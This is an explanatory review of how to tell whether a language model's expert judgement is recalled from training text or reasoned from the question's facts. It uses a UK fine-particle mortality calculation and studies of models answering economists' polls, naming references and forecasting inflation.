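# Telling recalled literature from reasoning when language models are asked for expert judgements

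## Recalled and reasoned judgements

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements, usually with stated uncertainty, about a quantity that nobody has measured. Nuclear regulators have used it to fill in risk models of power stations, and climate scientists have used it to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. In the last few years, researchers have begun to put the same kind of question to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model can work out an answer from the facts of the question or repeat a figure from its training text, and the two replies can look identical.

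### How a panel of experts arrives at a number

Simply asking experts what they think gives poor results. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Tony O'Hagan describes asking about 180 people on his courses to judge how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half of them gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million. The other half answered the same questions in reverse order. The group that started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

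Elicitation protocols exist largely to reduce such effects. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a one-day workshop for the UK Department of Health on how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The five experts had an evidence dossier, a single document of relevant data that experts can add to before the meeting. They spent the morning on training, a practice round and the dossier. Each expert then privately wrote down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising, then a median, then quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The bounds come first because people who start from a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The facilitator revealed everyone's figures only after this, and then opened the discussion. At the end the group agreed on what a rational, impartial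 observer would believe after hearing it all, and the facilitator fitted a probability distribution to that.

The workshop followed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software that O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley. They offer it for situations where hard data are sparse. GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis have used versions of it to judge a drug's chances of success, according to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025).

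The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. They send in estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and they revise their estimates, for two or more rounds. Roger Cooke's method scores the experts instead of having them exchange views. They answer the real questions along with "seed" questions, whose true answers the organisers already know, and those who do better on the seed questions get more weight in the final average. Nobody can say which of the three methods is the most accurate. O'Hagan points out that a fair trial would need many real experts, and quantities whose true values later became known.

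### Why the questions now go to language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, which is an obvious reason to ask a model instead. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) estimates that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. When the evidence changes, there is rarely a budget to call the panel back, but an analyst can ask a model again the same afternoon. Some experts are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 specialists that few people know both a field such as cyberattack and enough about AI to judge how one affects the other.

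The other attraction is that a model has absorbed a large part of the literature. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) builds its method on this stored knowledge, using it to approximate an expert's prior distribution, which is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new data. Recall is useful to someone who wants a summary of published opinion. It becomes a problem when the user wants a novel judgement, meaning one on a question with no published answer, and gets the summary anyway. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model's estimates reflect the data and refinement that went into its training.

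### An example: cleaner air and UK deaths

By what percentage would mortality in the United Kingdom fall if fine-particle pollution fell to the World Health Organization's guideline level? Fine particles (PM2.5) are up to 2.5 micrometres across, and the guideline is a yearly average of 5 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). The UK starts from about 8 µg/m³, the national exposure indicator for 2022 in *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025), by the Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants (COMEAP), which advises the UK government. *Air quality statistics in the UK, 1987 to 2024* (2025) gives a lower average of 7.2 µg/m³ at urban background stations in 2024. Defra's *Air quality statistics in the UK, 1987 to 2025* (2026) reports that this average rose 12 per cent in 2025, which brings it back to about 8 µg/m³.

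The remaining ingredient is the relative risk. COMEAP's *Statement on quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5*, from 2022, recommends 1.08 per 10 µg/m³: where the air carries ten more micrograms, people die at a rate 8 per cent higher. The underlying studies assume that the logarithm of the death rate rises in a straight line with concentration, an assumption COMEAP reviewed and kept in 2025. Every ten micrograms therefore multiply the rate by 1.08, and a change of *d* micrograms multiplies it by 1.08^(*d*/10). For a fall of three micrograms the multiplier is 1.08^(−0.3), or 0.977, so the answer is

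1 − 1.08^(−0.3) ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3 per cent.

This is the total fall after twenty years. COMEAP assumes that 30 per cent of the benefit arrives in the first year, 50 per cent over the next four years and the remaining 20 per cent by year twenty, so the fall in the first year would be about 0.7 per cent.

The arithmetic takes a minute, and almost all the expert judgement is in the choice of 1.08. COMEAP's figure was 1.06 until 2022. The newest European guidance, WHO's *Updated guidance on concentration–response functions for health risk assessment of air pollution* (2025), proposes 1.10.

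| Relative risk per 10 µg/m³ (95% interval) | Recommended by | Fall in mortality from 8 to 5 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (1.04–1.08) | COMEAP, 2018 | 1.7% (1.2–2.3%) |
| 1.08 (1.06–1.09) | COMEAP, 2022 | 2.3% (1.7–2.6%) |
| 1.10 (1.06–1.13) | WHO, 2025 | 2.8% (1.7–3.6%) |

Even these intervals do not account for nitrogen dioxide, which tends to occur together with fine particles. In the five studies that adjusted for it, the combined relative risk dropped from 1.07 to 1.02, which would leave a fall of only 0.6 per cent. Specialists have had to judge how much of the effect is due to the particles themselves, and a 2009 report by COMEAP includes a working paper on its members' uncertainty about this coefficient.

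### Four routes to the same figure

A model that replies "about 2.3 per cent" may be reproducing a result already calculated in a report in its training text, perhaps in new words. If so, the model recalled the conclusion itself and used the facts in the question only to retrieve it.

The model may instead have taken the 1.08, the 8 and the 5 from its training text and done the calculation. This counts as a reasoned answer because the model recalled the inputs but derived the conclusion, which it could have done even if nobody had ever published the result. Careful people also work this way. To estimate the number of long-term conditions among the very old in 2035, the organisers of the 2014 workshop split it into three factors. They took the existing rate and the population forecast from official data, and asked the experts only for the factor that no data could give them.

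Reasoning is easiest to distinguish from recall when the user supplies all three numbers and the log-linear assumption, and the model derives the answer from them. The model still relies on its training for general knowledge, such as what a relative risk is and how to raise a number to a power, but not for any facts about British air.

The last route is a default, an answer that hardly depends on the question. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked several models for prior distributions of typical effect sizes in psychology. One of them, Mistral 7B Instruct, always chose a t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails) with the same tail setting. Telling the models to answer as experts in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern still matters because a default can be correct by coincidence.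 For example, a model that replied "two or three per cent" to every question about cleaner air would be right about this one.

The final figure alone does not show how the model reached it. A reply of 1.7 per cent could come from COMEAP's old coefficient of 1.06 with a starting level of 8, from the current 1.08 with the 2024 starting level of 7.2, or directly from a published report. The definitions therefore have to depend on how the answer changes when the question changes. A reasoned answer changes when a relevant fact changes, in the direction and by roughly the amount that the fact requires, and stays the same when only the wording changes. A recalled conclusion depends on the names and phrases that prompt the model to recall it, while a default barely changes at all.

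*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines the categories a little differently. It uses "memorization" for near word-for-word reproduction, which fails once the wording changes much, "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a paraphrase, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. For someone who wants an expert judgement, a recalled conclusion can be either memorization or comprehension, because rewording somebody else's conclusion does not make it a new one.

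A model is unlikely to recall work published after its training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff is January 2025. For two of their three comparisons with human panels, they chose studies published after both dates. However, a later publication can repeat an earlier finding. The WHO guidance that gives the figure of 1.10 appeared in November 2025, after both cutoffs, but the figure comes from a review that Orellano and colleagues published in 2024, so Opus 4.1 could have learned it from the review.

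Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the training text. Selby and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 single rows from eleven datasets, with the column headings removed, and it named six of the datasets. Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, in which the training text holds many exercises of the same type but not the test item. A model trained on three school maths problems may have to reason about a fourth, but a model trained on ten thousand can answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern. Many health assessments use the formula above, so a model might fill in the template fluently even if its training text had no report on this particular question.

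### When the difference matters

Human experts also rely on recall. O'Hagan notes that they lean on evidence that comes easily to mind, which tends to be recent or their own, and that they may develop short cuts for the most common questions in their field. The evidence dossier is partly meant to correct for this. Recall is not a fault in itself, since an analyst who needs COMEAP's coefficient is better off with a model that recalls 1.08 than with one that arrives at 1.05 by reasoning.

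Recalling a published figure becomes a problem when conditions differ from those behind it. Colonna, Koutrakis and colleagues (2022), reviewing the evidence on PM2.5 and mortality, caution that applying results to little-studied places may involve considerable uncertainty. In the comparison COMEAP examined in 2025, risk rose most steeply at low concentrations in the Canadian and Norwegian groups, while among older Americans it dipped slightly over the lowest concentrations before rising. Even within the UK, a remembered 2.3 per cent can mislead, because Scotland's population-weighted average was 4.6 µg/m³ in 2022, already below the guideline.

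Recall can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. For example, she might ask a model for a prior distribution for the PM2.5 effect and then update it with data from a large study. If the model's distribution restates that study's result, with the same centre and standard error *s*, combining the two as normal distributions gives a standard error of *s*/√2, so her interval shrinks by about 30 per cent without any new evidence.

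Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when the sources overlap. COMEAP had two recent reviews that both arrived at 1.08, but their main analyses, which covered 25 and 33 studies, had 17 studies in common. O'Hagan gives facilitators a rule for the same problem among human experts: "Two people giving the same argument doesn't make it twice as valid." Five human experts have at least read different things over their careers, whereas five runs of one model share the same training text. If each run recalls 1.08 from COMEAP, the analyst has only one source for the figure, and COMEAP took it from one of those two reviews.

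## What models answer when asked directly, and why

A direct prompt is a single request for a judgement, with no evidence supplied and no intermediate steps required. Most people who type a question into a chatbot are writing a direct prompt. When specialists have already argued over the question in print, the model's answer tends to be close to the majority view, and any works it names tend to be famous. Several large studies document these tendencies, but the reasons for them are less settled, and some of the usual explanations have been tested very little.

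### Economists' polls

Since 2011 the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago has polled panels of prominent academic economists on short propositions about trade, taxation, monetary policy and financial regulation. Panellists choose one of five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and say how confident they are. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) took 885 of these propositions and 45,983 answers from 179 economists, and put each proposition to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

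Every model received the same prompt. It began "You are an expert academic economist", asked for an answer to "the following IGM poll question" (IGM was part of the panels' old name) and listed the five options. It then asked for a sentence or two of reasoning and a confidence score out of 10. The prompt named a poll whose results are public. It also asked for the answer before the reasoning, so a model that followed this order committed to an answer before writing any argument for it.

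The main score was the share of propositions on which a model picked the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored highest, at 64.6 per cent, and Grok 4.1 lowest, at 45.2 per cent. Newer models had no clear advantage, with GPT-4o scoring 61.4 per cent and the later GPT-5.1 scoring 58.3 per cent. When models missed the most common answer, they were usually only one step away from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step 96.6 per cent of the time, and only Grok 4.1 fell below 85 per cent.

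Individual economists matched their own panel's most common answer just 52.4 per cent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models beat that, so most of them resemble the panel's majority more closely than a typical panellist does. They also resemble one another. Gürdal and Torul compared every pair of models, and every pair of economists who had answered at least 100 of the same propositions:

| How often two respondents gave the same answer | All propositions | Least contested third | Most contested third |
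|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 69.4% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| Two economists | 39.1% | 46.5% | 31.2% |

Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company (69.2 against 70.8 per cent). An analyst who assembles a panel of models from five companies therefore gets much less variety than she would from five economists.

The models also rarely took strong positions. They chose "strongly agree" in 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 13.1 per cent for economists. They chose "agree" in 59.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for economists, but the economists' figures include abstentions. Among economists who gave an opinion, about 41 per cent chose "agree".

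There is weak evidence that the models may reproduce some economists' views more than others'. On the same proposition, 13 of the 15 models were more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with an ordinary panellist, by between 0.7 and 3 percentage points. All 15 matched the American panel more often than the European one. Recall would produce this pattern, since laureates and American economists appear in print a great deal. But the first result would also occur if laureates voted with the majority more often than their colleagues.

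### Where economists disagree

The models matched the economists less often on propositions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul suspected this was because the newer subjects, such as pandemic supply shocks and digital assets, were more contested, and they tested this with regressions. Once they controlled for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who chose "uncertain", the yearly rise in model error shrank by about 74 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. An increase of ten percentage points in "uncertain" votes was associated with about 0.08 of a step more error on the five-step scale. Even with these controls, the regression explained less than 9 per cent of the variation in error.

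Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text and do badly where none exists. The models do worse on contested questions, but this is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that worked out every answer for itself would show a similar drop. When a profession splits, perhaps only 40 per cent of the panel supports the most common answer, so anybody will match it less often. As the table shows, the economists also matched it less often.

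The models' confidence averaged 7.5 out of 10, against 5.8 for the economists, and some models' scores were barely lower when the economists were divided. Grok 4.1, with the worst match rate, scored 8.4 for confidence. In some of the most contested areas of finance and macroeconomics, fewer than 40 per cent of the models' answers matched, yet their confidence stayed high. A reader who sees only the reply cannot tell from its tone whether the literature behind it is divided.

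Gürdal and Torul also measured how strongly each model's one or two sentences of reasoning supported a position, by comparing them with five sample justifications, one for each option. The reasoning was far more forceful than the verdicts, with an average weight of 22.3 per cent on "strongly agree". For 12 of the 15 models, confidence was not significantly related to how ambiguous the reasoning was. This suggests that the verdict, the reasons and the confidence score do not all come from one line of argument. The method is rough because Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, wrote the sample justifications, and because similar wording is only a proxy for similar conviction.

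### The test at the training cutoff

If a model repeats answers from its training text, its errors should jump for propositions published just after its training cutoff. Gürdal and Torul tested for this jump with a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to a model's errors on propositions published in the year and a half before the cutoff and another to its errors on those published in the year and a half after, then measured the gap at the cutoff. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error rose by 0.213 of a step (p = 0.028). For Claude 3 Haiku, it changed by −0.053, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.664).

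They ran the test on these two old models because newer ones had too few polls after their cutoffs. They think some families of models rely on memorised precedents while others may generalise to new questions, but they add that a null result does not prove generalisation. The data also do not clearly show that the two models differ. If one treats the estimates as independent, the difference between the two models' jumps has a p-value of about 0.09.

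Older writing can also contain the answer to a new poll question, as it did for the WHO's 2025 figure. Economists, for example, have written about tariffs for more than two centuries. A model could therefore be recalling answers even if its error rate stays flat across the training cutoff, and only a jump in the error rate is informative.

The whole study has two limits. First, it scores models on agreement with the panel's majority, which can be wrong, so a model that disagreed for good reasons would lose marks just as a mistaken one would. Second, 13 of the 15 models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. The two that used it, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Reasoner, matched the panel 56.0 and 51.6 per cent of the time, which was no improvement. But because the study used a single prompt and a score that rewards consensus, the results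 don't show whether reasoning made their judgements better or worse.

### Default numbers

Someone building a risk model usually wants a number rather than a position. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each reply had to contain only an estimate and the two ends of a 95 per cent interval. The researchers calculated the true values from raw data and chose statistics that do not appear verbatim in published sources. The models' intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

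The models' estimates on an American health survey tended to be too low. The median estimate was 18.0 per cent, while the median true value was 40.3 per cent. Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a dummy forecaster that always answers 50 per cent. The models came closer than the dummy 97.5 per cent of the time when the true value was below 20 per cent, but only 57.8 per cent of the time when it was above 50 per cent.

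A model that answered "18 per cent" to every question would look just as good as the real models on the rare conditions, because 18 is nearer to any value below 34 than the dummy's constant answer of 50. But it would never beat the dummy on a condition that most people have, and the real models did so more often than not. Their answers leaned towards a low default but still varied with the condition.

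The effect-size priors that Selby and colleagues collected are an earlier and purer case. They took their question from a study in which six psychologists described typical small-to-medium effects in their specialisms. The measure was Cohen's δ, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. Most models centred their distributions on 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its distribution on about 0.5.

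Those numbers are familiar from psychology textbooks, which follow Jacob Cohen in calling 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Selby and colleagues do not attribute the models' answers to this convention, and the answers alone cannot prove that it shaped them. Still, the convention would explain why changing the branch of psychology made no noticeable difference. Across the experiments, answers varied more from model to model than from task to task.

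When Selby and colleagues asked about correlations instead, the models' answers had little in common with the real experts'. GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, and the other models gave U-shaped curves with most of the probability at the ends.

### Which works models name

Asking a model for references shows more directly what literature it has stored. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers. They asked it, without search access, for as many relevant references as each paper's bibliography contained. They could match about 43 per cent of the suggestions to a real publication.

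About 90 per cent of the GPT-4o suggestions that did exist were among the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, over twice the share in the papers' real bibliographies. The gap remained when Algaba and colleagues compared the suggestions with only the most-cited works in each real bibliography. The suggestions were about as close in subject to the papers as the real references were, so they were relevant as well as highly cited.

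This could mean that the model prefers famous works, or that famous works are the only ones it can name correctly. Some of the unmatched suggestions may be failed attempts at obscure papers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) give good grounds for the second explanation in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged its relevance. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1.

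For 16 models with known sizes, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve gives a quality of 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. Size accounted for 42 per cent of the variation and the number of works for a further 18 per cent.

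The theory behind the curve is that a network has to store far more facts than it has separate dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. The network can recall a fact only if its signal is stronger than the interference. Repetition in the training text strengthens the signal, and a larger network lowers the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data fit this theory but don't rule out others.

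Citation counts also suggest that models mostly recall well-known work. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median work had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion one. Larger models still recall the famous papers, but they also recall less-cited ones. When recall fails, models may give something like a default answer. Llama 3.2 1B offered nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references for all 24 topics.

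One of the study's authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four ran the validation. Human reviewers agreed with the service on 94.4 per cent of ratings, and it never rated an invented reference as real.

Models' recall of individual papers is patchier than these results might suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall showed GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess which journal had published each one. It named the right journal for 2.7 per cent of a set of uncited articles and 32.6 per cent of a set of very highly cited ones. Within a single journal, the model did not reliably do better on cited articles, and in *Chemical Engineering Journal* it did worse on them. It often gave the authors' institutions as "University of XYZ".

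Contrary to the usual conclusion, Thelwall argues that a small model assessing an ordinary article probably relies on the text in front of it, because it has memorized nothing about that article. Fame makes recall likely, and most of the literature is not famous. A model asked about an obscure quantity may therefore give a default answer or reason its way to one, but it repeats a famous study's answer when the question is close to that study.

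### Frequency in the training text

The most basic cause is how developers train these models. A model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in existing text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

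Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the passages stating Britain's coefficient for fine particles and mortality give the old value of 1.06, 30 per cent give 1.08 and the rest give something else. A perfectly trained model would give 1.06 a probability of 60 per cent, but an analyst sees only one answer from this distribution. If she sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, the model always writes its most probable continuation. It then answers 1.06 every time, even though 40 per cent of the passages give other values. Gürdal and Torul used this setting, as did Selby and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues used it for every model that allowed it, so their results show the effect at its largest.

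Of the proposed causes, repetition in the training text has the most evidence. Recall rises with the number of works on a topic in 37 of the 38 models that Smith and colleagues tested. Earlier research they review found that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs in training. Their own study is correlational, though, and they used the number of scholarly works as a stand-in because they did not have the models' training text. Proving the cause for expert literature would require training models on texts that differ only in how often they repeat a fact.

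Collins and Thorne (2026) add in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the written record is a skewed sample of what experts think. Collins once asked gravitational-wave physicists about a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. The physicists chose not to pursue it, for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal. Specialists make many such judgements in conversation and never publish them. A model that recalls the literature would therefore miss judgements that any insider could supply, particularly on new research, where little expert opinion has been published.

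Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which so much settled writing exists about a question that a model misses a small change that makes the usual answer absurd. One example is an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a probability problem about a game show with three doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, and later models succeeded. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new writing about the altered puzzle or to corrections people made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. But better reasoning would have led to the same success, so the improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

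### Training on human preferences

After the first stage, developers usually train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly, while staying fairly close to what it would have written before. If raters like familiar text for its own sake, this stage will push the model further towards the usual answer.

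Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They describe a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the answer before preference training and α measures the taste for the familiar. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

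*p*^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β).

Any positive α makes the exponent on *p* greater than one, which sharpens the original distribution. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and α/β is 2, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 per cent. The first answer becomes much more likely, although the raters never thought it was better than the others.

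Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for this bias in existing ratings. When raters had marked two answers to the same question as equally correct, the answer to which an untuned model gave the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. This is direct evidence of the bias, but the study does not directly show that it affects expert judgements, because the main experiments covered creative writing, simulated dialogue and questions with many acceptable answers. The bias seems likely to carry over, since a rater cannot check an estimate when nobody knows the true value, and has little to go on except whether it sounds right.

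Gürdal and Torul attribute the near-absence of "strongly agree" to preference training. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same models without preference training, which they did not do.

### Names, personas and bare numbers

The wording of a prompt also affects which part of the training text a model draws on. Technical terms and proper names occur alongside particular conclusions in that text, so including them in a prompt makes those conclusions more probable. For example, a prompt with the words "COMEAP", "PM2.5" and "coefficient" makes a model more likely to answer 1.08, the figure the committee recommends.

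Lorenz and Fritz have the clearest evidence on the effect of names. They asked panels of models to predict how well an AI agent would do on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the scores of other agents. When the names of the agents and tasks were hidden, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was −0.22, −0.40 and 0.30 on three benchmarks. When the names were shown, it rose to 0.97, 0.92 and 0.71, respectively. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, and descriptions of the tasks added little by themselves.

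The negative correlations would be expected if each panel guessed near the average of the scores it could see. Hiding a strong agent's score lowers that average, and so lowers the guess, while hiding a weak agent's score raises both. Without names, the panels did little more than average the visible scores.

Lorenz and Fritz take the result as proof that the estimates respond to evidence. It also shows how much a model can recall when given an agent's name. These interpretations are compatible. The models' written reasons compared the named agents' abilities, and a model that recalls those abilities and works out a score from them has given a reasoned answer. Two of the three benchmarks also came out after the two main models' training cutoffs, so the scores themselves are unlikely to have been in those models' training data.

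Evidence that an expert persona works as a cue is much weaker. When Selby and colleagues asked models to play experts, several gave more cautious distributions, with heavier tails, but the expert's specialism hardly mattered. Jackson and colleagues cite the same study as showing that personas had a positive effect on outputs, which is a generous reading. Gürdal and Torul gave every model the same persona, so their results cannot show what effect it had. The idea that "you are an expert" makes a model give the textbook answer is only a plausible guess.

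A request for a bare number could also favour recall by limiting how much computation the model can do before it answers. A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if the first token of the reply is already part of the answer, any derivation has to fit into the computation before it. Recalling "2.3 per cent" may fit easily. Deriving it takes several dependent steps, which are finding the starting concentration, the guideline and the coefficient, and then raising 1.08 to the power −0.3. These steps are easier when the model can write down each result. Models with extended reasoning are less constrained because they can work through the steps before the visible reply begins.

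Hobor and colleagues required bare numbers as answers but varied how much the models could reason first. They found no significant trend in accuracy across all the reasoning models, which suggests that lack of room to reason is not the main problem. GPT-5.2's median error did fall from 71 to 39 per cent between low and medium effort, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23 per cent throughout. This evidence is indirect, because a model that lacks the data cannot work out how many Germans are conscientious by reasoning, whereas the air-pollution question can be answered by arithmetic once the inputs are known. It is still unknown whether asking for a bare number makes recall more likely on questions of that second kind.

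### Answer keys

The last cause concerns how people grade models, both during and after training. Developers train reasoning models partly on problems with known answers and reward answers that match the key. If the grader looks only at the final answer, a model that remembers it gets the same reward as one that derives it. Novel judgements have no key, so developers cannot train on them in the same way. Models would therefore get plenty of practice at reaching answers that somebody already has. This is inferred from how the grading works, and none of the studies described here tests whether such grading makes models recall more when someone asks for an expert judgement.

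Evaluations can create the same incentive. Gürdal and Torul score a model by its agreement with the most common vote. Lorenz and Fritz count agreement with human panels as supporting evidence, though they also require accuracy on quantities they can check. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found it promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts or with known values. Agreement with experts is a reasonable goal, but an analyst who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that best reproduces a published panel may only have found the prompt that best retrieves the panel's report.

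## Checking whether an answer already exists

A model can recall an answer only if someone wrote it down and the model was trained on that text. Before asking for a judgement, an analyst can look for a published answer, compare its date with the model's training cutoff, and test whether the model can reproduce the document that contains it. These checks are better at showing that recall is possible than at ruling it out. The best evidence on how models judge new cases comes from experiments designed so that no published answer existed.

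### Searching for the answer and its neighbours

The obvious check is to search for the question itself and for every form its answer could take. For example, a report that gives the number of UK deaths avoided by meeting the WHO guideline also answers the question about percentages, because a model can divide that number by total deaths.

Published answers to almost the same question also matter, such as the same calculation for another country or an earlier year. For example, at a relative risk of 1.08, mortality would fall by 5.2 per cent in a country whose air starts at 12 µg/m³. A model that applied this figure to the UK would give more than twice the right answer.

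*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) documents AI agents (models with access to tools) making this kind of mistake. One of its physics problems is set in a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make that error when it had no web access.

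It helps to write down known answers to similar questions before asking the model. If its reply matches one of them where the conditions call for a different figure, the analyst has good reason to suspect recall. Failing to find an existing answer is weaker evidence against recall, since the training text may include pages that have gone offline or rank too low in search results to be noticed.

### Publication dates and training cutoffs

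If the search finds an answer, the next step is to check whether it first appeared before the model's training cutoff. An appearance in any form counts, including a preprint, conference abstract or press release.

The cutoff can be uncertain. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatMacro* that OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a cutoff of April 2023, but its documentation gives 1 December 2023. Companies may also update a model after release. Allowing a margin of several months is sensible, as is switching off web search, because a model that can search can read answers published after its cutoff.

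Alam and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, without web access, to estimate US inflation for the current month and forecast it for the next twelve. Each prompt gave a date and told the model not to use any information from after it. For dates between January 2019 and April 2024, the researchers sent the prompts in October 2025, when the true figures were already public. From May 2024 to June 2025, they had asked every hour in real time. They compared the current-month estimates with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland:

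| Period | Model's mean squared error, relative to the Cleveland Fed's | Months in which the model got the direction of change wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 (before the earlier cutoff date) | 2.2 times | 24% |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 12.8 times | 67% |
| May 2024 to June 2025 (real time) | 7.3 times | 54% |

After April 2023, the model predicted the direction no better than chance. The cutoff test on economists' questions was designed to detect this kind of sudden change, but the change has two possible causes. The model lacked the answers after the cutoff, and it also lacked the recent data that a forecaster would reason from. A human economist who had seen no news since April 2023 would have done badly too. When the researchers supplied the top ten Bing results, the forecasts varied more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

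The forecasts for May 2022 are better evidence that the model recalled answers. When the model was told that it was May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, it answered 8.6 per cent in 17.5 per cent of its replies. Inflation had not exceeded 5 per cent in the previous ten years. The true figure was 8.53 per cent in the seasonally adjusted series the researchers used, but news reports in June 2022 gave the headline figure, 8.6 per cent.

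Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is therefore not a safe way to test it on old questions. The instruction does not change the model's parameters, which store the figure. Even the replies that avoided 8.6 per cent may have been influenced by later knowledge, because the forecasts as a whole were higher than inflation in the preceding decade.

### Asking the model to complete the source

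An analyst can also test the model's memory directly, by asking it to reproduce the dataset, table or diagram it could copy an answer from. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, did this with causal networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers use a few well-known networks to test algorithms that infer causes from data. Tench and Demeester wanted a language model to act as the expert when such algorithms gave conflicting results, so they needed to know whether it had memorised the networks.

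The model was gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. It was given each network's name and subject and asked to list the arrows, with the added instruction "Do your best even if you don't believe you have the network memorized." The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the model judged whether two variables were causally linked, directly or indirectly.

| Network | True size | What the model listed | Correct on whether a link exists |
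|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA (causes of breathlessness) | 8 variables, 8 arrows | Every variable but one, with nearly perfect arrows | 68.4% |
| SPORTS (football results) | 9 variables, 15 arrows | 13 variables, 3 of them plausibly right; 2 correct arrows | 91.7% |
| PROPERTY (UK property investment) | 27 variables, 31 arrows | 25 variables, 2 of them right; no correct arrows | 43.9% |
| ALARM (patient monitoring) | 37 variables, 46 arrows | An empty list | 52.2% |
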